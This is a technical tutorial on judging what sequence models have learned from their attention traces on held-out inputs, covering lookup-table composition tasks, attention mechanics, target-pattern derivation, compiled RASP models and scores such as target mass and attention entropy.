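# Judging what a sequence model has learned from its attention on held-out inputs

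## What an attention trace shows and what it is used to decide

Many neural networks that process sequences, such as sentences or strings of symbols, have a component called attention. At each step, the network gives every input position a weight between 0 and 1. The weights for a step sum to 1, and the network draws on each position in proportion to its weight. Researchers can record and plot these weights for a given input. This record, called an attention trace, is easier to read than most data from inside a neural network because each weight belongs to one symbol and one step.

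Researchers use attention traces to judge what a network has learned. They run the network on held-out inputs, which were not used in training, and check whether the attention weight falls on the positions that a correct procedure would need. If it does, they conclude that the network has learned the procedure. How far that conclusion can be trusted depends on the task, the network's design and what else they have checked.

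### Memorised and systematic solutions

A model's solution is the procedure it has learned for turning inputs into outputs. Training data often don't determine which solution a model learns. *From Sequence to Attention*, a master's thesis by Korrel (2018), repeats an example from a 1998 paper by Gary Marcus. The task is to copy a string of three bits, and every string in the training set ends in 0. The rules "copy all three bits" and "copy the first two bits, then write 0" both fit the data perfectly. Given 111, the first rule produces 111 and the second produces 110. Marcus found that people settled on the first rule and neural networks on the second.

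A model can also solve a task without learning rules. *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (Hupkes, Singh and colleagues, 2018) places pure memorisation at one end of the range of possible solutions, where the model stores every training pair separately and cannot handle new inputs. A systematic solution applies a general rule to the parts of the input, so it also covers combinations absent from training. Both kinds of solution can score 100% on the training data.

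Accuracy on held-out inputs helps to distinguish a model that has learned a general rule from one that has only memorised its training examples, since the latter will fail on those inputs. But a low score doesn't show whether the model attended to the wrong part of the input or attended to the right part and processed it incorrectly.

### The lookup-table task

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, built a task that separates memorization from generalization. The task uses lookup tables, each of which maps every three-bit string to a three-bit string, with no two inputs sharing an output. There are eight such strings, so there are 8! = 40,320 possible tables, from which the experimenters drew eight at random. The tables follow no rule, so a model can only memorize them. Every output of one table is a valid input for the next, so any table can follow any other,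 and the only difficulty is in chaining them.

In the version that Hupkes and colleagues use, an input might be "001 t2 t1", which means applying table t2 to 001 and then t1 to the result. Table t2 turns 001 into 000, and t1 turns 000 into 011, so the model should write 001 000 011. The first output symbol copies the starting string. The original task did not have this copying step. Korrel explains that it makes the input and output equally long, so that each output symbol corresponds to one input symbol.

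Eight tables make 64 ordered pairs, so with eight starting strings there are 512 two-table problems. A model can solve them by memorising 512 separate answers, or by learning the 64 entries of the single tables and a rule for applying one table after another.

Withholding some of the 512 problems largely exposes the networks that only memorise. Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a running state). Most mastered the problems they had seen, but only about 2% got more than 80% of the withheld ones right. Even those few had probably not learned the full rule. In a further experiment, the researchers consistently scrambled the table names in two-table problems, so that a name meant one table on its own and a different table in a pair. A network that applied its knowledge of single tables to the pairs should have done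 worse. According to Korrel, overall performance did not change. Liška and colleagues concluded that the networks treat a pair of names as one label. Held-out accuracy had not revealed this because the withheld problems combined familiar pairs with new starting strings.

### How attention computes its weights

Most of the lookup-table studies use encoder-decoder models. The encoder reads the input and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. The decoder writes the output one symbol at a time. In early encoder-decoders, the decoder received a single vector that had to represent the whole input. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck for long sentences, and used attention to give the decoder access to all the encoder's vectors.

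The computation has three stages. Let $h_j$ be the encoder's vector for position $j$, and $s_{i-1}$ the decoder's state just before it writes output symbol $i$. A small network $a$, which learns along with the rest of the model, gives each position a score:

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j)$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

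Finally the model adds up the encoder's vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

Suppose the scores for 001, t2 and t1 at some step are 0, 4 and 0. The softmax gives weights of about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, and the sum $c_i$ is almost entirely the vector for t2. With scores of 0, 0.2 and 0, the weights are about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, and $c_i$ is close to a plain average. No weight is exactly zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive.

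The decoder combines $c_i$ with its own state and its previous output to produce the next symbol. Two details affect how to read the weights. First, in Bahdanau and colleagues' model, $h_j$ contains information about the whole input, with a focus on the neighbourhood of $j$, so the vector for t2 may also carry information about 001 and t1. Second, as Korrel, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Transcoding compositionally*, the decoder's state commonly starts as the encoder's final state, which encodes the entire input. The decoder can therefore also get information about the input in a way that the attention weights do not record.

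### What changes in a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which drops the recurrent networks and relies on attention throughout. Its main form is self-attention, in which the positions of one sequence attend to each other. Each position has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The score is the dot product of one position's query with another's key, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. Softmax and weighted sum follow as before. For all positions at once, with the vectors stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

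$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A transformer layer runs several of these computations in parallel. Each one, called an attention head, has its own learned queries, keys and values, and therefore its own attention weights. The layer also contains a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The original transformer's encoder stacks six layers of eight heads each, so the encoder alone produces 48 traces for one input. The researcher must choose which traces to read or how to average them.

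The second route past attention also takes a new form, a residual connection around each attention block that adds the block's input $x$ to its output before normalisation: $\text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Sublayer}(x))$. A position's content therefore passes up through the layers even if no head at any other position attends to it. By the fourth layer, the vector at the position of t2 may also contain information that earlier heads brought in from other positions, so a large weight on that position is a weight on the mixture.

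The correct trace also depends on the architecture. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) observes that each output in the lookup task depends only on the previous output and the current table. A recurrent decoder receives its previous output directly, so its attention needs to supply only the table. In a transformer that treats prompt and answer as one sequence, attention may have to fetch both. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reports this pattern in a one-layer transformer trained on chains of five one-to-one functions, which are similar to lookup tables. The attention weight is largest on the relevant data symbol and the relevant function name. The study analyzed a one-layer model because the attention maps of its 12-layer model were hard to read.

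### The trace as a grid

For an encoder-decoder, researchers usually draw the trace with one row per output symbol and one column per input symbol. Hupkes and colleagues plot a weight of 0 as a black cell and a weight of 1 as a white cell. The table below gives two such grids for "001 t2 t1", with numbers invented for illustration.

| Output symbol | Position needed | Systematic: weights on 001, t2, t1 | Diffuse: weights on 001, t2, t1 |
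|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 001 | **0.96**, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.36, 0.31, 0.33 |
| 000 | t2 | 0.03, **0.94**, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 |
| 011 | t1 | 0.01, 0.04, **0.95** | 0.29, 0.35, 0.36 |

The systematic trace appears as a bright diagonal. In the diffuse trace, every row is nearly flat, so the decoder receives almost the same average at each step. Differences between the second and third outputs must then come mostly from elsewhere, such as the decoder's own state. A trace can also be sharp and wrong, with a weight of 0.95 on t1 at the step that needs t2. Korrel and colleagues found both faults in their standard model, which either spread its attention or attended to irrelevant inputs.

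### From alignment plots to a test of learning

Bahdanau and colleagues printed the first such plots, for four English sentences and their French translations. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, except where the word order differed, as when "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne". The researchers took the plots to show which source words mattered for each translated word, and noted that the alignments agreed with intuition. They also argued that spreading weight over several words can be useful. To translate "the" in "the man", a model needs the next word too, since French has several forms of the article, and in their example the weight covered both words. Spread-out weight is therefore a fault only if the step needs a single position.

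*Neural Turing Machines*, from the same year (2014), comes closer to the later use. It describes a network that reads from and writes to an external memory using weights over memory locations. The researchers trained the network to copy sequences of up to 20 items, then tested it on longer ones, including sequences of 50. They examined how it interacted with the memory to work out which copying algorithm it had learned, and wrote that algorithm as a short program.

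Interest in the question grew when *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) showed that recurrent sequence models fail badly on tests that require them to extract systematic rules. Researchers wanted to know what the models had learned instead, and the attention weights were readily available. Hupkes and colleagues trained some lookup-table models with attentive guidance, an extra training loss that rewards a model for matching a given attention pattern, and compared traces on held-out problems. The guided models focused on the right input at the right time, while the others had diffuse attention. In *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019), Baan, Leible and colleagues later treated the guided and unguided models as compositional and non-compositional models with identical architectures.

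Researchers still use attention to judge what a model has learned, usually alongside other evidence. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) first compares a transformer's predictions with those of four ideal predictors, which differ in whether they memorise or generalise and in which statistics they use. It then examines attention, measuring, for example, how much the first layer attends to the preceding state.

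### The inference and its two claims

Korrel and colleagues justify the test by arguing that the vectors attention delivers largely determine the decoder's output, so the weights give insight into the type of solution the model has formed. The general inference is that if the weight falls on the right positions at the right steps on unseen inputs, the model has a systematic solution. This inference rests on two claims that need different evidence.

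A trace can directly establish that the weights follow the rule, provided that the researcher has fixed the expected pattern beforehand and looks at enough held-out inputs. In the lookup task, however, this shows only that the model takes the tables in order. The expected pattern is the same diagonal for every two-table problem, and a model that moves one position to the right at each step will produce it. The lookup itself happens in the decoder and does not appear in the trace, so a model with a perfect diagonal can still write the wrong string.

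A trace cannot establish the second claim, that what the weights select causes the output, because it contains only the weights. The model's design can make the claim more or less likely. Korrel and colleagues built seq2attn so that the decoder starts from a fixed vector with no information about the input, and attention delivers vectors that stand for single input symbols, taken before the encoder has mixed them. That decoder has little to work with except the selected symbol and its own previous output, which makes the claim plausible. An ordinary encoder-decoder offers no such assurance. Korrel warns that attention weights may be spurious and that a model might not use them much. This doubt later grew into a wider dispute over whether attention explains a model's output.

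The same doubt applies to diffuse traces, which researchers tend to read as a sign of memorisation. Liška and colleagues showed that a recurrent network can work through the tables in order without attention. They trained its hidden layer directly to keep track of the current table, the next table and the bits written so far, and the network solved 96% of single-table and two-table problems. A similar model with an attention component that it barely used could produce an entirely diffuse trace and still solve the problems systematically.

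## Choosing held-out inputs and writing down the expected pattern

A reader can explain almost any heatmap after seeing it. Suppose a lookup-table model has to apply t2 but puts most of its weight on t1, one position further right. This looks like a mistake, but a recurrent encoder's vector for t1 also carries information about the earlier t2, so a sympathetic reader could say that the model fetches both tables at once. That explanation has some basis, since *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* acknowledges that its own attention score treats early and late errors alike, although late ones matter less for this reason. If the weight had fallen on 001, the reader could have said that the model was going back to the starting string. If every outcome can be explained this way, no trace could count against the model, so a trace that looks right isn't evidence in its favour.

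*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes this as a general weakness of the field. Studies often lack concrete null and alternative outcomes, and judging pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, intended or not. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also calls for clear criteria for success or failure. For attention, this means that before opening the trace, the researcher writes down the input, the positions needed at each step, the layer and head to read (or a rule for choosing them), and the result that would count as a failure. In the example above, the researcher would also decide whether an attention weight that falls one position late counts as a hit.

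Leavitt and Morcos accept that an exploratory visualisation can suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. A pattern noticed in one batch of traces can become the target pattern for a fresh batch.

### Kinds of held-out input

Held-out inputs can differ from the training data in several ways, and a good trace on one kind may be little evidence of a good trace on another. Hupkes and colleagues built three test sets of increasing difficulty from the 64 two-table compositions.

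| Test set | What the training data lack | What the model has still seen |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | 2 of the 8 starting strings for each composition | Every composition, with six other strings |
| Held-out compositions | 8 of the 64 compositions, with all their strings | The same tables, alone and in other compositions |
| Held-out tables | Every composition containing t7 or t8 | t7 and t8 on their own, as in "000 t7" |

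Held-out inputs reveal when a model has only stored whole problems, but not when it treats each pair of tables as a single label, as Liška and colleagues' networks did. When Liška and colleagues trained 7,000 networks only on compositions, with no single-table problems, 5.55% of the networks got more than 90% of the withheld problems right, compared with 0.75% in their main search. A network evidently doesn't need to learn the tables separately first to succeed on this test.

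Held-out compositions remove the single-label shortcut because the training data contains no label for the pair. The model has to reuse what it learned about each table elsewhere in training.

With held-out tables, the model must also use a table in an unfamiliar role. Of the 64 compositions, 28 contain t7 or t8, and the model sees none of them in training. It has applied t7 only to the starting string. In "001 t2 t7", it must apply t7 in a new position, to a string it has just computed. A trace is especially useful here because it can help explain a wrong output. If the weight reaches t7 at the right step, the model has probably failed to apply the table; if the weight goes elsewhere, it may have failed to find it. Baan and colleagues added a fourth test set that combines t7 with t8, so that neither table is paired with one the model has seen in a composition.

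Longer inputs add steps that the model has never had to take and positions that compete for its attention. *Location Attention* trains on chains of one to four tables and tests on five sets with chains of five to nine. Shorter inputs can be unfamiliar too. Hupkes and colleagues also used a symbol-rewriting task, in which a model replaces each input symbol with three output symbols from that input symbol's own set. The training inputs had 5 to 10 symbols, and the tests included inputs of 1 to 4 and of 11 to 15.

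Finally, an input may be possible in training but very rare. Among all chains of four tables drawn from six, only 6 in 1,296 repeat one table throughout. On "000 t1 t1 t1 t1", a model that finds the next table by its name has four identical candidates, and only their positions distinguish them. (In the symbol-rewriting data, no training input repeats a symbol, but one test set has inputs that do.) Flip-flop tasks, in which a model must recall the most recently stored bit, also have test sets of rare inputs, such as those with unusually long gaps since the last store. Failures on rare inputs are easy to miss because they barely affect average accuracy. They are also harder to excuse than failures on inputs absent from training, because the training data may not have determined the rule for those.

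### From an algorithm to a target pattern

To derive a target pattern, the researcher writes down, for each output symbol, the position of the input symbol the algorithm needs at that step, counting from 0. For "001 t2 t1", the pattern is the diagonal 0, 1, 2. In symbol rewriting, each input symbol produces three outputs, so the pattern for the input AAB is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2.

The derivation is more informative when the order of reading differs from the order of writing. *Location Attention* includes a reversed version of the lookup task, in which the tables come before the starting string and the model applies the nearest one first. It also adds a full stop to the input, which the model should attend to when it writes an end marker. Take the input "t2 t1 t1 000 .", where t1 turns both 000 and 110 into 110, and t2 turns 110 into 100:

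| Output | What the algorithm does | What it needs | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Copies the starting string | 000 | 3 |
| 110 | Applies the nearest table to 000 | second t1 | 2 |
| 110 | Applies the next table to 110 | first t1 | 1 |
| 100 | Applies the last table to 110 | t2 | 0 |
| end marker | Stops | full stop | 4 |

The target pattern is 3, 2, 1, 0, 4. Simply moving one position to the right at each step can't produce it.

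Another variant tests whether the model can find its starting point. Up to ten irrelevant tables come before an exclamation mark, and only the tables after the mark count. For "000 t6 t3 ! t1 t1 t2 .", the same derivation gives the pattern 0, 4, 5, 6, 7. Three of the paper's four printed examples also list the position of the exclamation mark, so their patterns have one more entry than there are outputs. Comparing the length of the pattern with the length of the output catches this error before it affects a score.

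### When several algorithms are correct

A mismatch with the target pattern may only mean that the model uses a different correct algorithm. To check for this, evaluators can list the pattern each plausible algorithm would produce, then choose inputs on which those patterns differ.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models that had to track the order of a set of objects through a sequence of permutations, or reorderings. Before presenting their findings, they described four algorithms and the experimental results they would expect from each.

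Their pseudocode also yields attention patterns. In the sequential algorithm, each position waits until its left neighbour has computed the order so far, and then reads it. In the associative algorithm, the model combines neighbouring permutations and then combines the results, so in layer $l$ each position reads the one $2^{l-1}$ places back. With two permutations, both algorithms have the last position read position 0 in layer 1, so a researcher could not distinguish them by their attention patterns, however many inputs of that length were tested. With four, the associative algorithm has the last position read position 2 in layer 1 and position 1 in layer 2, while the sequential algorithm has it read position 2 in layer 3.

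Sometimes the inputs also need to be divided into groups. Another of the four algorithms first works out parity, which is whether an even or odd number of swaps would produce the final order, and then uses an associative procedure for the rest. Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence and restored parts of the original computation to see when the original answer returned. They expected this algorithm to look like the plain associative one if the change preserved parity, but not if it altered parity. Averaging over both kinds of input would have obscured the difference between the two algorithms. The trained models used one of these two algorithms, and which one a given model learned was highly random.

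### Algorithms that fix no pattern

Some algorithms put few constraints on the attention weights. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, studied a task in which a model must replace each symbol with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, so A B D D B B becomes 1 3 2 2 3 3. They constructed two kinds of solution for a one-layer transformer. In relation-based counting, attention compares symbols, and the weight between two positions depends on whether their symbols match. In inventory-based counting, every position can receive the same average of the whole sequence, and the feed-forward layer extracts the count, using at least one hidden neuron for each symbol in the alphabet. Uniform attention weights are therefore consistent with inventory-based counting, but also with a model that has learned nothing.

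Relation-based counting justifies expecting only that matching and non-matching symbols receive different weights, not that matching symbols receive high ones. In one trained model with 99.9% accuracy, matching symbols received comparatively low weights, and the weight on a special start symbol varied with the count. Finding different weights doesn't prove that a model uses relation-based counting, either. Models with softmax attention and no start symbol gave matching symbols more weight, but came close to full accuracy only when their embedding size and number of hidden neurons both exceeded the size of the alphabet, which suggests inventory-based counting.

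If an algorithm predicts no particular pattern, the researcher should say so in advance and not count the trace as evidence for or against it. Other evidence then has to be used, such as how large a feed-forward layer the model needs, or the result of an intervention.

### Programs with known attention patterns

Deriving patterns by hand becomes difficult when a transformer has several layers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A `select` operation compares every pair of positions and marks those that satisfy a condition. An `aggregate` operation averages the values at the marked positions. Together they act as an attention head, while operations on single positions act as the feed-forward layer. Reversing a sequence takes two lines:

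```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", `flip` gives the target pattern by marking position 2 for the first output, position 1 for the second and position 0 for the third. RASP also has to compute `length`, using a head that attends equally to every position, so the full program predicts a flat pattern in layer 1 and a reversed diagonal in layer 2.

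Weiss and colleagues compared such predictions with trained transformers. In the model trained to reverse sequences, the layer 2 head matched `flip`, but the layer 1 head favoured the last position instead of spreading its weight evenly. The best trained models reached at least 99.5% accuracy on seven of eight tasks, but the attention fully matched the program on only one.

A model can sort successfully with attention very different from the attention pattern of a reasonable program. The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but one-layer transformers averaged at least 99% accuracy with nearly uniform attention. Weiss and colleagues suggest that these models exploit the small alphabet: one head can count how often every symbol occurs, and each position can then work out its output. When the researchers added a training loss that rewarded each program's attention patterns, transformers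 learned those patterns for sorting and two other tasks, with over 99% accuracy. The sorting program was therefore feasible, but ordinary training had produced something else. If a model's attention doesn't match a program's, that is evidence against that program, but the model may still have a systematic solution.

A compiled model avoids this uncertainty because its algorithm is known from the start. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights without training. It converts each `select` and `aggregate` pair into an attention head and each operation on single positions into a feed-forward block, then assigns them to layers. One of its example programs sorts distinct numbers by counting, for each number, how many are no larger, and then moving each number to the resulting place. For the input 3 1 2, the head that moves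 the numbers should read from positions 1, 2 and 0, in that order, counting from 0 and excluding the start symbol that the compiler requires.

A practitioner can first run the recording and scoring code on a compiled model, where the attention pattern is known. If the score doesn't recover that pattern, the code or the score is wrong. Compiled models can also be used to check whether the score treats unused attention as meaningful. Tracr's architecture always begins with an attention layer, even when the program doesn't need one, and the weights in an unneeded layer play no role in the computation.

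Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a minimum bar, since these models are much simpler than trained ones. Making compiled models more realistic can also make the known answer less reliable. When they compressed the sorting model into fewer dimensions, it kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compressed model appeared to have switched to a different encoding of the target position.

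More programs have since become available. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one collection of 121 RASP programs and another of 86 with their compiled transformers. Other researchers work in the opposite direction, training transformers that they can convert into readable code. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to build two models that detect an "a" followed by a "b", one with a single joint rule and one with a separate test for each letter. The models agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters. Researchers can use pairs like this to check whether a method can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

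### What to compare

A single attention trace means little without others to compare it with, and the models being compared should receive the same input. Hupkes and colleagues contrast focused and diffuse attention by showing a guided model on a held-out composition and an unguided model on a held-out input. Some of the visible difference could therefore come from the inputs, although the guided model had the harder kind.

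Each model also needs an input resembling its training data. If its attention is diffuse on that input too, the held-out input's unfamiliarity can't be the cause. If its attention is sharp on familiar inputs and diffuse on held-out ones, the model has learned a pattern that doesn't carry over.

An untrained copy of the model gives a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several interpretability methods, including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. If a trained model comes no closer to the target pattern than its untrained copy, the trace is no evidence that training taught it that pattern. Liška and colleagues used a stricter control for accuracy, training networks on compositions whose names had no consistent relation to the underlying tables. These networks still solved 4.56% of the withheld problems on average,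 compared with 19.60% for the ordinary networks and 0.01% for random answers in the right format. The same control would work for attention, because it separates the effects of training in general from those of learning the rule.

Several training runs are necessary because the same architecture can reach different solutions. Liška and colleagues retrained one of their most successful initialisations and one of their least successful 1,000 times each, and found that the initialisation had no effect on the odds of success. They attributed the differences between runs to the order of the training examples and weight updates. Random seeds should therefore vary the order of the data as well as the starting weights. Hupkes and colleagues also generated four new versions of the data and trained two models of each type on each version.

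The traces should also include both right and wrong answers, because right answers alone can't show whether attention contributes to the errors. If the weight follows the target pattern just as closely when the model is wrong, the errors probably arise after attention has selected the input. If the errors coincide with misplaced weight, attention is a plausible cause, and an intervention can test whether it is.

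## Recording a trace and scoring it

Comparing traces across models, inputs and training runs requires numerical scores, which depend on what the researcher records. In a transformer, attention can look systematic or diffuse depending on which heads and layers the researcher chooses.

### Which weights to record

In an encoder-decoder transformer, cross-attention links each output step to the positions of the input, so its grid has the same form as the recurrent ones. Models that treat prompt and answer as a single sequence have only self-attention, and they produce each symbol at the position before it. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained transformers to read a list of numbers and a separator, then write the numbers in ascending order. These models produce the smallest number at the separator's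 row and the next number at the smallest number's row. A researcher studying how the model chose a symbol therefore needs the row before the one labelled with that symbol.

The columns of a self-attention grid also include the model's earlier output. In some of the sorting models, the first attention layer shifted weight away from the list, towards the separator and the numbers already written, as the gap between one number and the next grew. A score computed only on the input columns would miss that weight, so the amount that falls outside the input is worth recording.

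Averaging over heads makes the output manageable but can create patterns that no head has. Suppose one head puts all its weight on positions 0, 1 and 2 in turn, and another does the same for 2, 1 and 0. The first and last rows of their average are split equally between two positions, though neither head splits its weight. The entropy of the averaged weights is never lower than the average of the heads' own entropies, so averaging can exaggerate spread. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which uses attention entropy to study how language models learn to reason, averages the heads in a layer before computing entropy. Its score therefore measures the spread of the whole layer, and a layer whose heads each focus sharply on different positions would score as diffuse.

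### Combining layers with attention rollout

Because the vectors in a transformer's upper layers already mix several symbols, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information passing along one link. For each layer $l$, it averages the heads into one matrix $W^{(l)}$ and accounts for the residual connection by giving every position half its weight on itself:

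$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

It then multiplies the layers together:

$$R^{(l)} = A^{(l)}A^{(l-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

For example, a two-layer model might read "001 t2 t1". In layer 1, t2 attends only to 001, and t1 attends only to itself. In layer 2, t1 attends only to t2, so its raw layer 2 weights are (0, 1, 0). Rollout gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) because half the weight comes from t1 itself, and the half that comes through t2 is split equally between t2 and 001.

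Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the average rank correlation between weight and importance was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, where there is little mixing between words to undo, raw attention did better, at 0.69 against 0.32. Rollout's last-layer advantage was smaller for a sentiment classifier, with importance measured by gradients, where the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

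Rollout is also less suitable for a row-by-row target pattern than it may seem. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, point out that the rows of such a product can converge on one common profile. They measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

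$\kappa$ is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when some pair of rows has no position in common. In transformers trained to predict age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. Biccari and colleagues warn that this convergence alone is not evidence of learning. A systematic trace needs different rows to point to different positions, so when $\kappa$ is near 0, rollout can't show a trace even if every layer contains one.

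Decoders cause a further problem, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema expected this to bias rollout towards the start of the sequence and advised correcting for the number of positions each one can attend to. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a competing method, tried an adapted form of rollout on a decoder that handles images and instead found large artefacts at the last two image patches. For a small model with a stated algorithm, it is usually safer to score individual heads in the layer the algorithm specifies, and to use rollout only for predictions about the original input symbols.

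### Feeding the model its own outputs or the correct ones

At each step, the researcher can feed a decoder either its own previous output symbol or the correct one. Feeding it the correct symbol is called teacher forcing, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes as part of standard language-model training. The two settings can give very different traces for the same model and input.

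Suppose a model copies "A B C D" by finding the last symbol it wrote and reading the one after it. At the second step it makes a single mistake, reading A again and writing A instead of B.

| Step | Target position | Position read, correct outputs supplied | Position read, own outputs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If the model is given the correct B, it reads C and D on time. If it is given its own A instead, it reads the symbol after A, which is B, and then C, so every later row is one position late. As a result, 3/4 of the rows are correct in the first setting and 1/4 in the second, although the model made one mistake in both and applied its rule correctly afterwards.

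Giving the model the correct previous outputs isolates how attention selects a position given a good history, which makes rows comparable across models. Letting it read its own outputs shows what happens in use. A practitioner can record both traces and score the second one twice, in full and up to the first wrong output. A large difference between those two scores suggests that one error has displaced the rows after it. A model reading its own outputs may also stop early or carry on too long, so that the trace no longer has one row per target. The practitioner should decide in advance how to count missing and extra rows.

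### Five scores

Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the weight at step $i$ on position $j$, with $T$ steps and $n$ positions, and let $t_i$ be the target position at step $i$. Target mass is the average weight on the target:

$$M = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{i,t_i}$$

Largest-weight accuracy is the share of steps at which the target has the largest weight:

$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j \alpha_{ij} = t_i\right]$$

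The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Gatmiry and colleagues use this kind of score to report that, at average gap sizes, one layer of their better sorting models attends to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time and another layer about 86%.

Attention entropy measures the spread of one row, in bits if the logarithm has base 2, and the score is its mean over steps:

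$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\log_2\alpha_{ij}$$

A more direct measure of spread counts the positions whose weight exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$N_i(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\alpha_{ij} > \theta]$$

The squared distance compares two traces $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the same size:

$$D(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\alpha_{ij}-\beta_{ij})^2$$

The distance between two traces is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they put all their weight on different positions at every step. The second trace can be another model's or the target pattern, which has 1 at each target and 0 elsewhere.

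| Score | Value for perfectly flat attention | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target mass | $1/n$ | Where the remaining weight went |
| Largest-weight accuracy | About $1/n$, if ties break at random | How narrow the lead was |
| Entropy | $\log_2 n$ | Whether the weight is in the right place |
| Positions above $\theta$ | $n$ if $n < 1/\theta$, otherwise 0 | Which positions they are |
| Squared distance to the target pattern | $1 - 1/n$ | Whether the weight is spread out or misplaced |

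Every value in the middle column changes with input length. A target mass of 0.30 is slightly below what flat attention gives on three positions (0.33) but three times what it gives on ten (0.10). Maximum entropy is 1.58 bits for three positions and 6.64 for a hundred, so a rise in entropy on longer inputs doesn't by itself show that a model has stopped attending to its target.

The usual correction for length divides entropy by $\log_2 n$, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* uses this as its default. In self-attention, $n$ must be the number of positions visible to that row. The correction overcompensates for some heads. A head that always splits its weight equally between two positions has an entropy of 1 bit at any length, but its normalised entropy falls from 0.63 with three positions to 0.15 with a hundred. The paper also defines two variants, one that computes entropy over only the $k$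 largest weights and one that uses only the first 256 positions. Both limit the effect of length, but they discard weight that may matter. Reporting both raw and normalised entropy is safer than relying on either alone.

A fixed threshold can miss diffuse attention on long inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues count positions with weight above 0.04 to estimate how many candidates a sorting model is choosing between. A flat row over 25 or more positions has no weight above 0.04, so it would count as zero candidates. Squared distance can also understate differences on long inputs. If two heads spread their weight evenly over opposite halves of a hundred positions, they never attend to the same place, but the squared distance between them is only 0.04 because each nonzero weight is 0.02.

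### Three invented traces

The example below uses three input positions with the target pattern 0, 1, 2. Trace C is trace A with the last two weights swapped in rows 2 and 3.

| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **0.94**, 0.03, 0.03 | **0.40**, 0.33, 0.27 | **0.94**, 0.03, 0.03 |
| Row 2 | 0.04, **0.92**, 0.04 | 0.30, **0.36**, 0.34 | 0.04, **0.04**, 0.92 |
| Row 3 | 0.02, 0.05, **0.93** | 0.28, 0.35, **0.37** | 0.02, 0.93, **0.05** |
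| Target mass | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Largest-weight accuracy | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Mean entropy (bits) | 0.43 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| Positions above 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Squared distance to target pattern | 0.01 | 0.58 | 1.18 |

Trace A is systematic, B is diffuse, and C is sharp but has the two tables in the wrong order. Target mass separates A from the others but barely distinguishes B from C. Largest-weight accuracy gives both A and B perfect scores, though B's largest weight in row 2 exceeds the next largest by only 0.02. Entropy and the threshold count can't distinguish A from C.

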